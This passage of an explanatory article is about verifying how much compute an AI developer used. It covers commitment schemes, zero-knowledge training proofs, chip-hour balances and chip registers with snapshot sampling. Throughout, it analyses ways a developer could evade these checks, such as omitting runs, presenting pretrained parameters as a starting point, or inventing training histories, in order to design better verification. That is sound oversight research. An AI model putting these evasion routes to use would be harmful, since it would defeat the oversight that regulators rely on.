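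An exchange that repeats this at every level can reduce its declared debt to the balance of its largest customer, even if every customer checks. Including the two balances separately in the hash fixes this. The exchange must then commit to one pair of numbers, and if it chooses 5 and 0, Bob will see a balance of 0 instead of his 3 coins. Chalkias and colleagues attribute this fix to two earlier papers, including *Breaking the binding* (Hu, Zhang and Guo, 2019).

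The flaw has been hard to get rid of. In 2020 Chalkias and colleagues wrote that the original scheme was still dominant in the industry. Summa, a software project for such proofs, started with the repaired tree but later switched to the broken one. In *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) found that several high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs incorrectly. Some used weak hash functions or shortened the hashes to 8 bytes, and some did not give each customer a unique identifier, which allows the clash attacks known from voting.

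A developer can avoid the tree problem by publishing the full list of commitments. *LPOR* (2026) points out that the public can recompute a total by multiplying the listed commitments, but not from a Merkle root alone. An exchange needs a tree because it has millions of customers, but a list of a few thousand runs is short enough for everyone to download. The Merkle root is then useful mainly for confirming that everyone has the same list.

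### The chance that an omission goes unnoticed

Suppose an exchange leaves out n customers, and each of them checks with probability p, independently of the others. Any one of them fails to check with probability 1 − p. The exchange escapes only if all n of them fail to check, so

chance that nobody notices = (1 − p)^n

The earlier odds that altered ballots go unnoticed came from the simple formula. Dagher and colleagues give a more exact version for a fixed number of customers who check, and it puts the chance of omissions going undetected slightly lower. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) shows that even if only 1% of customers check, an exchange has only a 50% chance of hiding 69 omissions.

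| What is missing | Receipts outside the company (n) | Chance that each holder checks (p) | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 customers' balances | 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 69 customers' balances | 69 | 1% | 50% |
| One training run on rented chips | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| The same run, if the holder always checks | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| One training run on the developer's own chips | 0 | Any | 100% |

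The formula depends on the number of missing records, not their size. This matters less for an exchange, because customers with a lot of money are more likely to check. But a developer can remove 76% of its total by leaving out run A alone.

Issuing more receipts for the same run doesn't necessarily help. If a cloud company receives one receipt for each of 50 days, it will probably check all of them or none, so the chance that nobody notices stays near 90%. Three separate holders who each check half the time would reduce that chance to 12.5%, if they decide independently and each can recognise the run.

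The assumption of independent, random checks often fails for exchanges too. Customers usually download their proofs from the exchange's own website, so the exchange can learn who checks and take coins from customers who don't. Complaints may also have no effect, because customers sometimes misread their balances and a few angry posts are easy to dismiss.

Jump Crypto models both effects for an exchange where about 1% of customers check. If the exchange can't predict who they are and a single complaint exposes it, it can leave out only about ten customers and still have a 90% chance of escaping detection. With 99% predictive power, it can leave out 1,054. If it also takes 50 complaints to expose the exchange, the number rises to 411,795. Jump Crypto doesn't claim these settings are realistic, but the number of customers the exchange can leave out depends heavily on them.

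Some of these problems are easier to solve for training compute. If everyone downloads the full list, the developer can't tell which supplier is looking for which run. A law could require cloud companies to check, which would raise p to 1 for rented chips. Cloud companies keep detailed bills, so they should make fewer mistakes than an exchange's customers. The cloud company and the developer can also both sign the record of a run. Exchanges can't easily get signatures from their customers, who mostly log in with passwords and don't want to look after signing keys.

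A legal duty to check won't help if the cloud company is on the developer's side. Mohamed and Karame describe the equivalent problem at an exchange. Shortly before a proof is due, the exchange asks Alice for permission to record her balance as zero, and in return promises to pay her before other customers if it runs out of money. Alice doesn't check, and the declared debt falls. If she later doubts the exchange, she can still check, find the zero and claim to be a victim, so she takes little risk. A single large customer may be enough to hide the loss. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a similar reason to cooperate.

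Mohamed and Karame propose that customers sign every change to their balance and that auditors verify all the signatures. Alice would then have to sign for the zero, and could no longer claim that the exchange had cheated her. A cloud company would likewise have to sign a false figure. This might deter it, because the signature would be evidence against it if someone later found the true bill. Customers whose balances haven't changed also don't have to check every new proof. But the scheme requires each entry to have an owner outside the exchange, and a run on the developer's own chips has no owner outside the developer.

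### What subtotals reveal

Unless an outside party holds a record of every run, outsiders need something else to compare with the developer's records. A single company-wide total is of little use for this, but subtotals can help. A subtotal for one site can be compared with the site's electricity bill, one for a quarter with the developer's spending on chips, and one for a model with a legal threshold or an outside estimate.

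A developer opens a subtotal in the same way as the total. Outsiders multiply only the commitments for the runs in the subtotal, and the developer publishes the matching sums of sizes and random numbers. The developer can also confidentially show one subtotal to a regulator and another to a bank. Because both subtotals come from the same commitments, the developer can't give them different figures for the same runs.

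Each subtotal reveals some information, however, and two subtotals can together reveal a figure that neither reveals alone. Suppose runs A and C took place in Texas and run B in Ohio, and that A and B finished in the first quarter and C in the second. The developer publishes totals of 47 and 3 for the two quarters, then 41 and 9 for Texas and Ohio. C was the only run in the second quarter, so it used 3, and B was the only run in Ohio, so it used 9. Subtracting 9 from 47 gives 38 for A, so readers can work out the figures for all three runs.

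Running totals have the same weakness. If a developer reports a cumulative 47 in September and 50 in October, and the list has grown by one commitment, the new run's size was 3. Todd noticed a similar problem in Maxwell's tree. An attacker who knows about a few changes to someone's account, perhaps from paying money into it, can look for matching changes in successive proofs and work out an upper limit on the balance, or sometimes the exact amount. Chalkias and colleagues warn that proofs published every few weeks or months would also let competitors follow how a business is doing.

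Subtracting totals made under different counting rules can also reveal a hidden figure. In the earlier example of a developer with six kinds of work, the released model's total was 9 × 10^25 FLOP under one rule and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP under another. The rules differed only in whether they counted the compute used to generate the private training text, so anyone who saw both totals would learn that generating it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

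Developers have several ways to limit this. They can add entries of size zero, which hides the number of runs but not the size of the only real run in a subtotal. Chalkias and colleagues describe a scheme that randomly splits each balance into several parts and shuffles them, which makes single entries less informative but also leaves the sums unchanged. A developer could also withhold subtotals that cover only a few runs. For most developers, that would probably rule out subtotals for individual models, because one long pretraining run usually makes up most of the compute.

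The best compromise may be to publish exact subtotals rarely and use range proofs the rest of the time. A proof that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP shows that it is under the legal threshold and reveals only an upper limit to competitors. It is less useful for checking compute against an electricity bill, because an inspector needs the exact figure for that and would have to see it in confidence.

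### Company secrecy and ballot secrecy

A company's secrets are easier to protect than a voter's in one important way, because a voting system has to keep a vote secret even when the voter wants to reveal it. If Alice could prove how she voted, someone could pay or threaten her to do so. In a system built on Pedersen commitments, she must not be able to show a vote buyer the random number behind her ballot, because the buyer could use it to confirm her vote.

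*Provisions* gives every customer this kind of number, and a scheme for training compute can do the same. A developer may show the size of a run to an inspector today and to the public in two years without violating anyone's rights. The main risk is that a large investor or a foreign government will also demand to see the figure, because the developer can now prove it.

Pedersen commitments hide their contents permanently, but they prevent changes only while nobody can find the exponent that links g and h. That suits ballots, which should stay secret for a voter's whole life. A developer's records, however, have to stay fixed for as long as someone might want to audit them, so a mathematical breakthrough that revealed the exponent would harm those records more than the secrecy of old votes.

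Companies are also worse off than voters because they have so few records. A total from thousands of voters reveals almost nothing about any one of them, unless they all voted the same way. With only three runs, a cloud company that hosted B and C can subtract their combined 12 from the published total of 50 and learn that A was 38.

If the developer hands over 38 and 20, an inspector can compute 4^38 × 9^20, get 13, and so confirm directly that 38 is the figure the developer committed to for run A. To find out whether the chips really performed 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the inspector has to examine the run itself.

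## Showing that one run used the compute it states

An inspector might examine run A for a customer who paid for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training and wants to know that the developer did at least that much. A regulator worried that the developer understated its compute would instead want to know that it did no more than that. Researchers have mostly worked on the customer's problem, and solving it doesn't automatically solve the regulator's.

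### A minimum or a maximum

Suppose run A actually took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, in 125,000 steps of 4 × 10^20 FLOP each. Each step processes one batch of data and adjusts the parameters once. The developer can prove the first 95,000 steps, which add up to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP it wants to report. The proof is valid because those steps took place, but it doesn't cover the other 30,000.

Many proofs of training show only that a company did the training it promised. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if a company skips or reorders the promised updates, changes the settings or uses data that the agreed policy forbids. This protects a customer from a supplier that doesn't do the work as agreed. But a company that did everything it had promised and then kept training could still prove the promised part.

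Such a proof can set a maximum on the run's compute only if the regulator fixes both ends of the run. If the proof must end with the released model's parameters, the developer can't leave out the last 30,000 steps. It could still leave out the first 30,000 by presenting a partly trained model as its starting point, so the proof must also begin with untrained parameters. In between, each step must start from exactly the parameters that the previous step produced. Any extra training between steps would change the parameters, so the next step would fail this requirement.

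### Repeating parts of a run

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, logs the training process. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), the log contains checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the data points used and the settings of the updates. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the recorded updates and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

Checkpoints take up a lot of space. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that proof-of-learning would have needed 9.2 megabytes per training step for a small model. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 95,000 steps would take about 77 petabytes. A developer would have to save far fewer copies, so the auditor would have to repeat longer stretches of training between them.

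The comparison also can't be exact, because rounding depends on the order of additions. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that two runs of the same procedure from different random starts end with different parameters, and both results are valid. The auditor can reproduce only a short stretch of training from a shared starting point, and only up to rounding. The auditor therefore has to accept a result that is close enough, so a forger can submit one that differs slightly from the true result.

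Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed and still pass when an auditor repeats segments of the run. Someone who stole a model could invent a training history for it, and a developer that exceeded a compute threshold could try to invent a shorter history that ends with the same model.

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which an auditor checks that the declared run reproduces the claimed results and looks for signs that the developer made up the declaration without doing the run. One test for such signs uses the model's checkpoints. A language model fits text unusually well for a while after training on it, so the checkpoints show roughly the order of the training data.

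In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found this kind of test reasonably fast but unreliable at detecting added data, which is what a regulator worried about understated compute needs to find. A model trained on all the declared text in the declared order can pass even if it was also trained on other data.

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a more direct method, in which an auditor repeats the training while controlling how the hardware rounds numbers, so that the results match if the developer reported the run honestly. On one small image model, this was about 220 times as efficient per step as an early zero-knowledge proof. But the developer has to trust the auditor with its data, and repeating all of run A would take another 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

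Newer methods repeat only a sample of the training run. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes a Merkle root of its checkpoints after training, and auditors then choose which intervals to repeat. The root prevents the developer from swapping checkpoints after learning which intervals the auditors chose.

Liu and Sharma record every update in a signed chain. Each record contains hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the parameters before and after the update. Their software also repeats a random 1% of the updates. Someone who alters the parameters without changing the fingerprint has to alter a great many of them, which makes the repeated updates more likely to expose the change.

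For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. In tests on a smaller model, it detected nearly every insertion, removal or substitution of data large enough to meaningfully affect the model's behaviour. The method comes close to what a regulator needs because it is designed to rule out undeclared updates between the start and end of a run.

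The weak point of Liu and Sharma's method is the program that signs the records. It runs in scrambled form on the developer's own machine, and they assume that the developer can't forge its output. They designed the method mainly to make machine learning papers more trustworthy, and the assumption may be good enough for that. It is much harder to accept when the developer is a company that controls a whole cluster and wants to stay below a legal threshold.

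### A counter that must stay below a maximum

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor wouldn't need to see the model or the data, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. Many earlier proofs also revealed the training procedure, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

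In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published the most detailed plan for getting around these problems, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They start from an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run costs about 500,000 times as much as the training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. They estimate that their own design would add only 2% to 10% to the developer's costs.

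Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting parameters and a specification of one complete training step. The specification lists the model's layers, the order of the arithmetic and the way the software selects each batch of data. The developer keeps the specification secret and shows the auditor only its hash. The developer also publishes a maximum for the run's total compute.

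The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer must prove that it carried out one full training step on them. The developer couldn't prepare this step before committing because it couldn't know which items the auditor would pick.

During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines. Without the taps, all the evidence would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation it never ran. A cheaper version would use the programmable network cards already in many clusters, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' software and supply chain.

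The auditor also commits to a random number before training and reveals it only after the developer's hashes are final. The number determines which steps, layers and results the developer must open. For each selected step, the developer reloads the parameters and repeats the work on its own chips. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the selected results follow from the committed inputs by the declared arithmetic. If those results passed between machines, the proof also shows that they match what the taps recorded.

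Most of the arithmetic in a training step is multiplying large grids of numbers, and each number in the resulting grid is a sum of thousands of products. The proof recalculates a random selection of these sums. If 1% of the numbers in a grid are wrong, each check has a 99% chance of missing the errors, but the chance that 4,605 checks all miss them is 0.99^4605, or about one in 10^20. Proving every number would take roughly 100,000 times as much work.

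Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known shortcut for checking such multiplications. The checker multiplies both the inputs and the claimed result by the same random list of numbers and compares the answers. This works for exact arithmetic, but AI chips round as they go, so the answers can differ slightly even when the developer is honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore use sampling instead, and list finding a better shortcut as an open problem.

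Each proof of a step also updates a running count of the compute used:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step

F(t) is the count after step t, and F_step is the compute for that step. The proof is valid only if F(t) is no higher than the published maximum. If run A has a maximum of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and each step takes 4 × 10^20, the developer can prove up to 100,000 steps. One more would take the count to 4.00004 × 10^25, so no valid proof of that step would exist. Updating and checking the count takes one addition and one comparison, which adds almost no compute.

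However, the counter calculates F_step from the specification, much as the usual formula calculates compute from parameters and tokens. It doesn't measure what the chips did. If the specification describes a model half the size of the real one, F_step will be far too low. The counter's result is therefore only as reliable as the checks that the developer followed the specification.

### How an understated run would be caught

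In their appendix, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe four ways a developer that wants to stay under a threshold could use more compute than it declares.

The developer could train a wider model than it declared, with larger grids of parameters in each layer. But the hash tree for the starting parameters depends on the real size of the grids, so the positions of the parameters in the tree would not match the declared size. The developer would fail the first time the auditor asked it to open a parameter.

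A developer could also add undeclared layers. The chain of hashes would then end at the last declared layer, but the real computation would continue past it. The adjustments calculated on the way back through the model would also differ from the declared ones, and the machines would exchange more data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a single challenge to expose at least one of these differences.

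If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps will use data that isn't in the committed dataset. The chance of catching this with Q random checks of the input data is

1 − α^(−Q)

A developer that declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP but used 1.2 × 10^26 would need a third more data than it declared, and 16 checks would have a 99% chance of detecting the excess. Two checks would give the same chance if it used ten times the declared data, but it would take 49 if it used only 10% more.

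Finally, the developer could train for more steps than it reports. In a large run, the machines exchange data at every step, so the auditor only has to compare the number of exchanges the taps recorded with the number of steps in the published chain. This check takes very little work and gives a maximum almost directly. But it requires taps on every relevant cable, and they can't record a job that runs inside a single server. If the cluster also does other work, the auditor has to distinguish that work's traffic from the training traffic.

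Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 if they only had to verify a compute threshold. A more general audit of whether the developer followed its specification could cost $7 million to $14 million. Compute is cheaper to check because hiding a lot of it requires changing something large, such as the model's size or the number of steps.

The appendix doesn't cover the earlier example of a developer that leaves out its first 30,000 steps. That developer could train a model for 30,000 steps before making any commitment, commit to the result as its starting parameters, and then run 95,000 supervised steps. Every hash would be correct, the taps would record the right number of exchanges, and the counter would start from zero.

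Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave it to a later upgrade to prove where the starting parameters came from. The developer could generate them from a public random number using a published procedure, which anyone could repeat. The procedure would have to specify every rounding rule, since any difference in the result would change the hash. If the developer wanted to start from an existing model instead, the counter could begin with that model's proven total. Until something like this exists, the counter gives a maximum only for work done after the commitment.

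### What the estimates rest on

The reported overhead of 2% to 10% is mostly an extrapolation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much making the chips add numbers in a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192 tokens. They then applied these percentages to Llama 3.1 405B and added an estimated 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing.

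This test didn't include a kind of parallel training that large models need, in which the chips in a server share the work of a single layer. The standard software for combining the chips' results isn't repeatable for large messages, and the settings that make it repeatable cut connection speed by 64% to 89%. The slowdown in training could be small, since chips can calculate while they exchange data, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not tested this on a complete run.

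Most of the saving compared with 5 × 10^5 comes from proving much less. By their estimate, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. In a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, an average step costs $1,000, so proving it would cost 14 times as much as running it. Proving all the steps would cost $1.4 billion, and even those proofs would check only a sample of the numbers in each step. Their proposal is to use ten full-step proofs and about 10,600 smaller challenges, for a total of $326,000.

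Sampling training steps is a reasonable way to catch large understatements of compute. If 1% of steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000 of them, the chance of missing every false step is about 4 in 100,000. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1% chance of including it. A developer can't hide much compute in one step, so this weakness matters more for other claims, such as a promise not to train on certain data.

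Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list 13 open problems, and they think the riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. In the backward half, the software works out how to change each parameter. Their first goal is a proof for a model with only a million parameters. If proving the backward half turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

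Hardware faults are another of the 13. A chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have included roughly 300 to 3,000 such errors. An auditor who samples one can't tell it from tampering, and a dishonest developer might try to blame its tampering on hardware faults.

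The design also leaves out several common kinds of training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The software decides during the run which parts of the model process each token, so the developer would have to commit to these choices too.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The developer would have to prove how it generated and scored each attempt.
- **Training across several data centres.** Different organisations may control different parts of the network, so no single auditor can tap all of it.

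These gaps are serious because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, and reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add all three later without starting over. They chose ordinary pretraining as their first target because it is simpler and still uses the largest single block of compute.

### What has been built

Garg and colleagues published the first practical zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) extended these proofs to neural networks that recognise images, and a system called Kaizen followed in 2024. VeriLoRA (2026) can handle language models with 13 billion parameters, but it works only for fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

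*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reaches 13 billion parameters, because its proof covers only how well the finished model predicts a text that the auditor chooses, not the training.

| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 1,000 parameters | Training a logistic regression | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
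| Kaizen | 10 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on a small addition | 5.5 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The finished model's result on 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes |

The figure for VeriLoRA comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a November survey that also measured several systems on the same type of chip. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself, depending on the length of the text. VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000. If a full training run had the highest of these overheads, proving a $100 million run would cost about $1.1 trillion.

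Proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are poorly suited to. They must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for the 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

Committing to results during the run and checking a sample later looks more promising. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that does this with trusted hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Its overhead was 11% to 36%, well above the 2% to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for their more demanding design. The systems are too different to compare directly, but the 2% to 10% estimate may be optimistic.

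### Can the finished model reveal the compute?

The computation needed for a zkLLMPoT proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so the method is attractive for very long runs. The developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't train the model to do well on that text. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate measurements on synthetic data and did not time complete proofs of real models.

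A proof that depends only on a model's final parameters takes little computation because it leaves out the training. It therefore can't distinguish between training histories that end with the same parameters, which a check of compute needs to do. Suppose one developer uses 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another steals a copy of the file. Both can produce the same proof, though the thief did no training. The proof would also be the same if the first developer had done four failed runs first.

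A very good result could still make a regulator suspicious of a low compute figure, but better methods could also explain the result. The zero-knowledge proof would make the performance figure more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show whether unreported compute or better methods produced that performance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to combine their proofs of individual steps into a single proof of the whole run, which would be about 200 kilobytes however long the run was. But to make it, the developer has to commit to every step as it happens, which is why the proof can include a count of compute.

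Even a valid proof that a large model ran doesn't show that the run took much computation. Xia and colleagues point out that a company can choose parameters that reduce a nominally large model's calculations to those of a much smaller one. The proof of the large model's output would still verify. A developer could use this method to overstate its compute, though not to hide it, so a minimum isn't always easy to prove either.

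### Work outside the committed run

Suppose the remaining problems are solved and the counter for run A ends at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the starting parameters were untrained and the final hash matches the released model, the developer can't have hidden a substantial amount of training between the start and end of the run, but it could still have used a lot of compute outside run A.

Undeclared compute could enter the run as data. A developer might use a large model to write training text, add the text to its dataset and only then make the commitment. The proof would show that the run used this text but not how much compute it took to produce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for verification hardware attached to AI chips, lists this as an open problem.

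A developer could also do five full-size runs on other machines, choose the best settings and repeat the run that used them under supervision. The proof would cover only the repeat. This would be an expensive way to cheat, and most counting rules exclude failed runs anyway, but a regulator that wants to count all development compute couldn't rely on the proof.

Taps around a whole data centre would make some of this harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that a developer can't secretly take out the results of undeclared work. That limits what the developer can do with that cluster, but not with another that has no taps. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine repeated computations with a check that the declared jobs account for nearly everything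 the chips did.

Even a perfect proof could leave out much of a model's compute, as the earlier example of a developer with six kinds of work shows. Under the European Commission's rule, the developer's released model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. As designed, the counter would cover only the 6 × 10^25 for pretraining. It would leave out the 2 × 10^25 for writing private training text, which came before the dataset commitment, and the 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which the design does not yet cover. The developer could therefore prove that its committed run stayed below 7 × 10^25 FLOP even though the model's total was above 10^26.

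## Finding runs that were left out

Even a perfect proof for run A would not show what the developer's other chips were doing at the time. In an election, checking that votes came from eligible voters depends on the electoral roll. Nobody can draw up a similar list of training runs in advance, because a developer can start a new run whenever it has free chips.

Chips are easier to list than runs. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can work out how much computing they could have done in a given period, and ask the developer to explain how all of it was used. If some of it is left unexplained, a run may be missing.

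### A balance of chip-hours

One chip available for one hour is a chip-hour. For any period,

registered chips × hours = declared training + declared other use + idle time + unaccounted compute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre would use such a balance. The data centre logs what its chips do and lets a verifier check the log. The developer can't prove directly that a forbidden run never happened, but it may be able to prove that too few unverified chip-hours remain for one.

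Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and the period is 90 days, which gives 216 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, the chips can perform

100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.3% of this capacity, or 7 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 takes about a third, or 70 million. The developer might then submit this balance:

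| Entry | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 110 | 51% |
| Declared other use, mostly serving customers | 76 | 35% |
| Idle time | 23 | 11% |
| Unaccounted compute | 7 | 3% |
| **Registered chips × hours** | **216** | **100%** |

The last 7 million chip-hours are enough for one hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, but only a tenth of what a run of 10^26 would need.

The other entries aren't exact. Over this fleet and period, one percentage point of utilisation equals 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three quarters of a 10^25 FLOP run. Meta's utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B ranged from 38% to 43%. If our developer says that its declared training ran at 40% when it ran at 43%, the work took 102 million chip-hours, not 110 million. The extra chip-hours are enough for a second hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and the unaccounted entry stays the same.

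A run of 10^26 FLOP wouldn't fit into this gap. It would need 70 million chip-hours, which would leave the developer only 40 million for its declared training. Completing that training in 40 million chip-hours would require 110% utilisation.

Idle time is just as uncertain. Meta stated only that more than 90% of its training time was effective. In the example, the difference between losing 1% and 9% of the time is 17 million chip-hours, enough for two runs of 10^25 FLOP. The temperature around the chips can also affect training speed. As an example, Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training speed, which varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

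These errors are percentages, so their absolute size grows with the fleet, while the hidden run stays the same size. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta has announced that it will buy 350,000 H100s. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 1% of those chips' capacity over 90 days.

### The chip register

The balance also depends on a complete list of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed starting the list at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the size that efficient AI training requires. An international group of governments would monitor their production lines and follow the chips through cutting and packaging to their first owner. If any went missing along the way, the last holder would be held responsible.

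Owners would then report every resale and breakage. Inspectors would pick serial numbers from the register and check that those chips were where the owner claimed, so that nobody could secretly pass chips on.

Chips already in use are harder to register. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them and expected them to matter less as newer ones became faster. But Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. They think inspectors could still find out who owns many of the older chips and where they are.

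Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to keep a register accurate. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but inspectors would need access to the building. Alternatively, servers around the world could check a chip's rough location by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from a different place.

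The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, requires itemised lists of the material at each site. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar confidential report for data centres, covering chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand it. That is a good reason to doubt a global register, but it is less of an obstacle to a national one. For example, President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports of large clusters without needing an international body.

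### Sampling chips for undeclared training

Shavit wanted the register mainly so that inspectors could pick chips from it at random. Each chip would keep traces of what it trained, and inspectors would look for traces that match no declared run.

A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of the parameters. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software briefly halts the work and saves a copy of the piece, called a snapshot, to the owner's storage. The software keeps a hash of the snapshot on the chip or sends the hash to a server the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew them in advance could load harmless parameters just before each one.

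Inspectors later visit the chips in their sample, or have the servers sent to a neutral site. They check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must supply the original snapshot and a history of the run that produced it, including data, settings and saved copies of the model. The inspectors test this history by repeating parts of the run on machines that both sides trust. If a snapshot fits no declared run, the developer has left one out.

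Because Shavit's inspectors begin with the chips instead of the published records, they can find runs that have no record at all.

To catch a run with probability p, they must inspect at least s chips in each monitoring period:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))) × Tm / T

Here q is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tm and T are the lengths of the monitoring period and the run, in days. The share is q = H / (a × T × C), where H is the run's size in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, and C is the number of chips the developer has. The term 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days and a 90-day monitoring period, that chance is above 99.9%.

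If the run also lasts 90 days, the formula simplifies to ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where p is the desired chance of detection and q is the share of chips the run occupies. For a run that occupies 3.3% of the chips, a 95% chance of detection requires about 90 inspections, because each inspection has a 96.7% chance of missing the run and 0.967^90 is just under 5%. For a run of 10^26, which occupies a third of the chips, the same chance of detection requires only eight inspections.

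Ninety inspections in a fleet of 100,000 is remarkably few, but the figure rests on several assumptions:

- The register lists all of the developer's chips, and the inspectors choose among them at random.
- The hidden run uses 3.3% of the chips for the whole period.
- Every chip in the run has saved a snapshot from it.
- Inspectors notice any tampering with a chip or its log.
- The developer can't invent a history that explains the snapshot away.

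The developer can't gain much by changing the second of these. If it used all 100,000 chips for three days instead, each would have about a one in four chance of saving a snapshot in that time, and 11 inspections would be enough. Shavit also shows that using fewer chips for longer barely helps, because inspectors return in every monitoring period.

Shavit's own figures are based on a more cautious assumption, that a hidden run uses each chip at its full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then needs only 1.3% of the chips in the example, and detecting it takes about 230 inspections.

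Shavit also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the legal limit. A snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. This restriction matters less if developers must record every run, since any snapshot from an unrecorded run would then be evidence. It still matters when a developer declares a run but claims to have stopped it early.

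The last assumption in the list is the weakest. If inspectors recognised an invented history only half the time, and the tests were independent, about 180 inspections would compensate. But a developer that has found a way to fool the test can use it for every chip, so more inspections wouldn't help. Shavit acknowledged that existing tests were rules of thumb without a security proof, and left finding better ones to later researchers.

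AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell this work apart from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from saving snapshots. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor, which is a serious gap because the purpose is to find runs the developer wants to hide.

### How later reviews judged the design

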